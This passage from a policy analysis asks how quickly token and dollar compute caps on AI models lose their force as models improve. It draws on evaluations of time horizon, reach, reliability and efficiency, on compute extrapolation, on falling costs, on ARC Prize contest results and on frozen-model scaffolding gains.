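Someone could try to keep up by lowering the cap. How far they would have to lower it depends on how much a model's horizon shrinks when it gets fewer tokens. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens made horizons six or seven times as long. Lyptus Research found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, a fivefold increase, lengthened its horizon 3.4 times, from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

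If the horizon grows as tokens^c, these results put c between about 0.6 and 0.76. Cancelling a year of progress then means dividing the cap by

5.9^(1/c)

which comes to between 10 and 19. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have to fall to somewhere between 130,000 and 250,000 within a year. The agent in the earlier example, which rereads its whole history at every step, would use up 250,000 tokens in about 16 steps. A cap that tight would stop most long jobs, including harmless ones.

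By the same figures, a tenfold safety margin, like the one in the earlier example, would be gone in roughly nine to twelve months.

The calculation applies a relationship that AISI and Lyptus measured at larger budgets to smaller ones, where it may not hold. AISI's figures may also overstate the effect of extra tokens. In July 2026, it estimated frontier models' time horizon at only about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview solving all of the longest tasks at that cap. One possible reason is that AISI fitted the July horizons to what it calls token-censored success rates. The term suggests that AISI took the low-budget results from longer runs and ignored everything after the first 2.5 million tokens. If so, the results could be lower because agents paced themselves for the larger budget.

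Models' capabilities under a compute cap seem to grow faster when the cap is larger. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months, the horizon at the larger budget would double about every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year. The trend is based on few models, but it agrees with the finding that newer models gain more from extra compute.

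### Harder tasks, steadier success or fewer tokens

A new model could do better under a cap because it needs fewer output tokens per successful run (efficiency), succeeds more often (reliability), or can solve tasks that the old model could not (reach). McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects by comparing successive models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated how each measure changed with model generation, allowing for task difficulty.

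| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag hacking | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| TerminalBench | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Slightly higher | Higher | Slightly fewer |
| FrontierMath | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Higher | No clear change | Fewer |

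McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from reach and reliability. On hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, both improved more on harder tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues found a similar effect of model generation when they repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model could solve. They did this because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens, so their averages can hide savings on the old tasks. But they counted only output tokens, and most of an agent's token budget goes to rereading input. A model that solves a task in half as many steps saves far more input than output, so efficiency may matter more than their results suggest.

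Whether lowering a cap can work depends on how a new model improves. If the model only needed half as many tokens, halving the cap would restore the old limit. A gain in reliability has the same effect as a few extra attempts. For example, a model that succeeds 30% of the time needs seven attempts to match one that succeeds 90% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a success.

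A gain in reach has no such exchange rate, because the old model failed the task at every budget anyone tried. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a simulated network with stronger security than *The Last Ones* and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. An evaluator who had tested only Sol would have had no successful run on which to base a cap for its successors.

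Of the six benchmarks, the hacking tasks showed the largest gain in efficiency and the second-largest gain in reach. AISI's 4.7-month figure also comes from tasks of this kind, so a fixed cap probably loses its effect more slowly in fields such as medical advice.

AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Some of this may be chance. If two equally good models each solve a task half the time and each gets five attempts, there is a 38% chance that the second will solve it fewer times than the first. Chance has no such effect on tasks that both models always solve or both always fail.

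To the extent that the reversals are real, an evaluator who tests only the newest model can miss something an older one can do within the cap. Users who can still run both will get the better result on each task, so the evaluator should test both.

### Budgets beyond anything in training

A newer model may also keep improving at budgets where an older one had stopped. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it succeeds at tasks that software can check. Few of the model's attempts use more than some amount of compute, N, and Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, asks whether the model can make use of more than N after training.

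Tillman uses "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving when it uses more reasoning tokens than it did in training. A model without this ability stops improving at about the length of its longest training attempts. If those ran to 100,000 tokens, giving it a million would not help. The term can also apply to other ways of using compute, such as the number of agents in a team.

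Tillman sets N at the level where tasks that use N or less account for 99% of the compute in training. Without this rule, one unusual task could change the result. Suppose training includes ten million tasks that use 10^17 FLOP each and one that uses 10^21. That one task accounts for 0.1% of the compute, and the model can't have learned much from it, so N stays at 10^17.

Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the model's score at a budget x above N with what its earlier progress would predict:

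score at x = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

f is the curve that fits the model's scores up to N, extended to larger budgets. Suppose a model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens and reaches 50% at N = 100,000. The extended curve predicts 60% at a million tokens. If the model actually scores 55%, p is 0.5. If it still scores 55% at ten million tokens, the ceiling is about 10.

Tillman thinks there is good evidence that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 could not extrapolate. He believes developers began to master extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. The small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a tight cap is a simple example of this failure, because it barely used its larger allowance afterwards.

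The change Tillman describes appears in hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments with the security company Irregular on models from before and during November 2025. Earlier models' performance often levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings.

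Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public benchmark results only partly fits this pattern. It found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally risen over time, except on a test of reasoning over long documents. Each half-year's models also scored higher than earlier models with the same number of tokens. But the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend, unlike in AISI's cyber data. Some of these benchmarks are nearly saturated, so newer models have little room to improve.

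None of these results shows that a model has gone beyond its training, because outsiders don't know N. A developer who starts training on tasks that take 50 million tokens will get a model that can use 50 million tokens without any extrapolation. AISI also cannot say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which let the models condense their history and continue. Tillman acknowledges that the difference is mostly invisible from outside the companies.

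Whether a model can extrapolate still affects how much a cap restricts it. If it can't, a developer who knows N also knows roughly where longer runs stop helping, and a cap above that point hardly restricts the model. If the model can extrapolate, the developer can't tell from training records where the plateau is. Tillman thinks many ceilings may lie at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times N, if they exist at all, and nobody could afford to test that far. A cap then removes much more of what the model could otherwise do, but relaxing it slightly also restores more.

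### What the same result costs

A cap in dollars loosens faster than a cap in tokens because the price per token also falls. Ruiloba Portilla collects several estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls, and adds new ones based on the cost of running the benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Estimate | Cost falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|
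| Epoch AI, range across benchmarks | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI, median | 50 |
| Scher, price per token | 82 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted average | about 32,000 |
| The same average without one score level | 27 |

If prices fall by a factor of 73 per year, a job that costs $10 today would cost 14 cents in a year, and its cost would halve about every two months. At a factor of 9, the job would cost $1.11 in a year, and at a factor of 900, about one cent.

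The last two rows help explain why the estimates vary so much. For each score on the index, Ruiloba Portilla fitted a trend to the cost of the cheapest model that could reach it over time. The trend for a score of 20 starts with o1, the first reasoning model, which was expensive per token and used many tokens. Much cheaper models soon reached the same score. Leaving out this trend changes the weighted average more than a thousandfold, so the median is the safer figure.

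Short periods cause a similar problem. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the costs of models with similar ability on narrow cyber tasks, counting only tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open model released four months later, cost $6.12. If costs kept falling at that rate, they would fall 15-fold in a year. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a rate of about 9,000-fold a year. The second rate reflects DeepSeek's prices more than any lasting trend.

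Much of the fall in cost has no effect on a token cap. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A $2 cap would allow about 2.4 million tokens of Opus or 168 million of DeepSeek, while a token cap would allow the same number of either. More tokens didn't mean a better attack, though, since DeepSeek's model got less far on *The Last Ones* than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

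Chips and software also improve in ways that a count of arithmetic operations doesn't capture. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that gains in inference performance can be much larger than raw FLOP/s suggests, which is one reason Epoch AI has built a separate index for it. Such gains make tokens cheaper, so a dollar cap allows more of them, but a cap on the operations a system performs does not, unless the system also needs fewer operations.

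METR (2026) quotes work by Gundlach and colleagues which finds that a fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while reaching the frontier keeps requiring more spending. So a dollar cap may always keep users from the newest achievements, but those it rules out this year may be affordable next year.

### Contests on fixed hardware

Contests also show what the same amount of compute can do, because the organisers limit computation for everyone. In the ARC Prize contests, entrants submit a program that runs offline on hardware supplied by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, so the program cannot call a large model over the internet.

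On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original grid puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the contest's Grand Prize. Kaggle may have offered different hardware or time in the two years, but even a severalfold change in the compute budget would probably explain only part of the rise.

The improvement comes from both better methods and better models, since entrants can build on whatever open models exist when they enter. Case and Danger's entry, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, gives an idea of what a new method can add on its own. Their solver has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles and took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

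On Kaggle's hardware, the solver got through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left time to also run the winning entry from 2025. Together they scored 31.53%, about 7.5 points above the 2025 entry's winning score, although the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles. None of the new solver's work would have counted toward a token cap.

The 2026 contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games capped compute, and its best entry scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not under that cap, scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with the adapted one.

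A contest entry on fixed hardware therefore did about as well as a leading model in an ordinary scaffold, and much worse than a leading model in a good scaffold. The hidden games may differ between the contest and the model tests, so small gaps in score mean little. Contest teams also spend months on one kind of puzzle, so their results are poor evidence of how fast a general system improves under a cap. They are better evidence of what a determined group can achieve on one narrow task, which is closer to the situation of someone trying to misuse a model.

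### When the model stays the same

All these trends involve new models. If a rule fixes both the compute cap and the model, the best score the model can reach under that cap stays the same. People can still find better ways to use the model, so the highest measured score may keep rising towards that limit.

Such discoveries can be large and sudden. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one for GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings give Sol the same kind of memory that the adapted set-up gave GPT-6 Astra. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

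A margin for a frozen model has to allow for discoveries like this, but not for a horizon that doubles every few months. The model's performance may stay flat for a long time and then improve a lot in a week, so an evaluator can't estimate the risk by extending a trend. Testing several scaffolds before setting the cap would help more, because the cap could then account for the improvements found.

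The rule must also identify the exact version of the model. AISI tested two versions of a model under the same name, Mythos Preview. The newer one completed *Cooling Tower*, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Freezing one model doesn't stop people from switching to another. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier, using the same 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On longer simulated attacks, the gap was just under seven months. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it with as many tokens as they can pay for, so a cap on the older model would have held back a determined user for only a few months.
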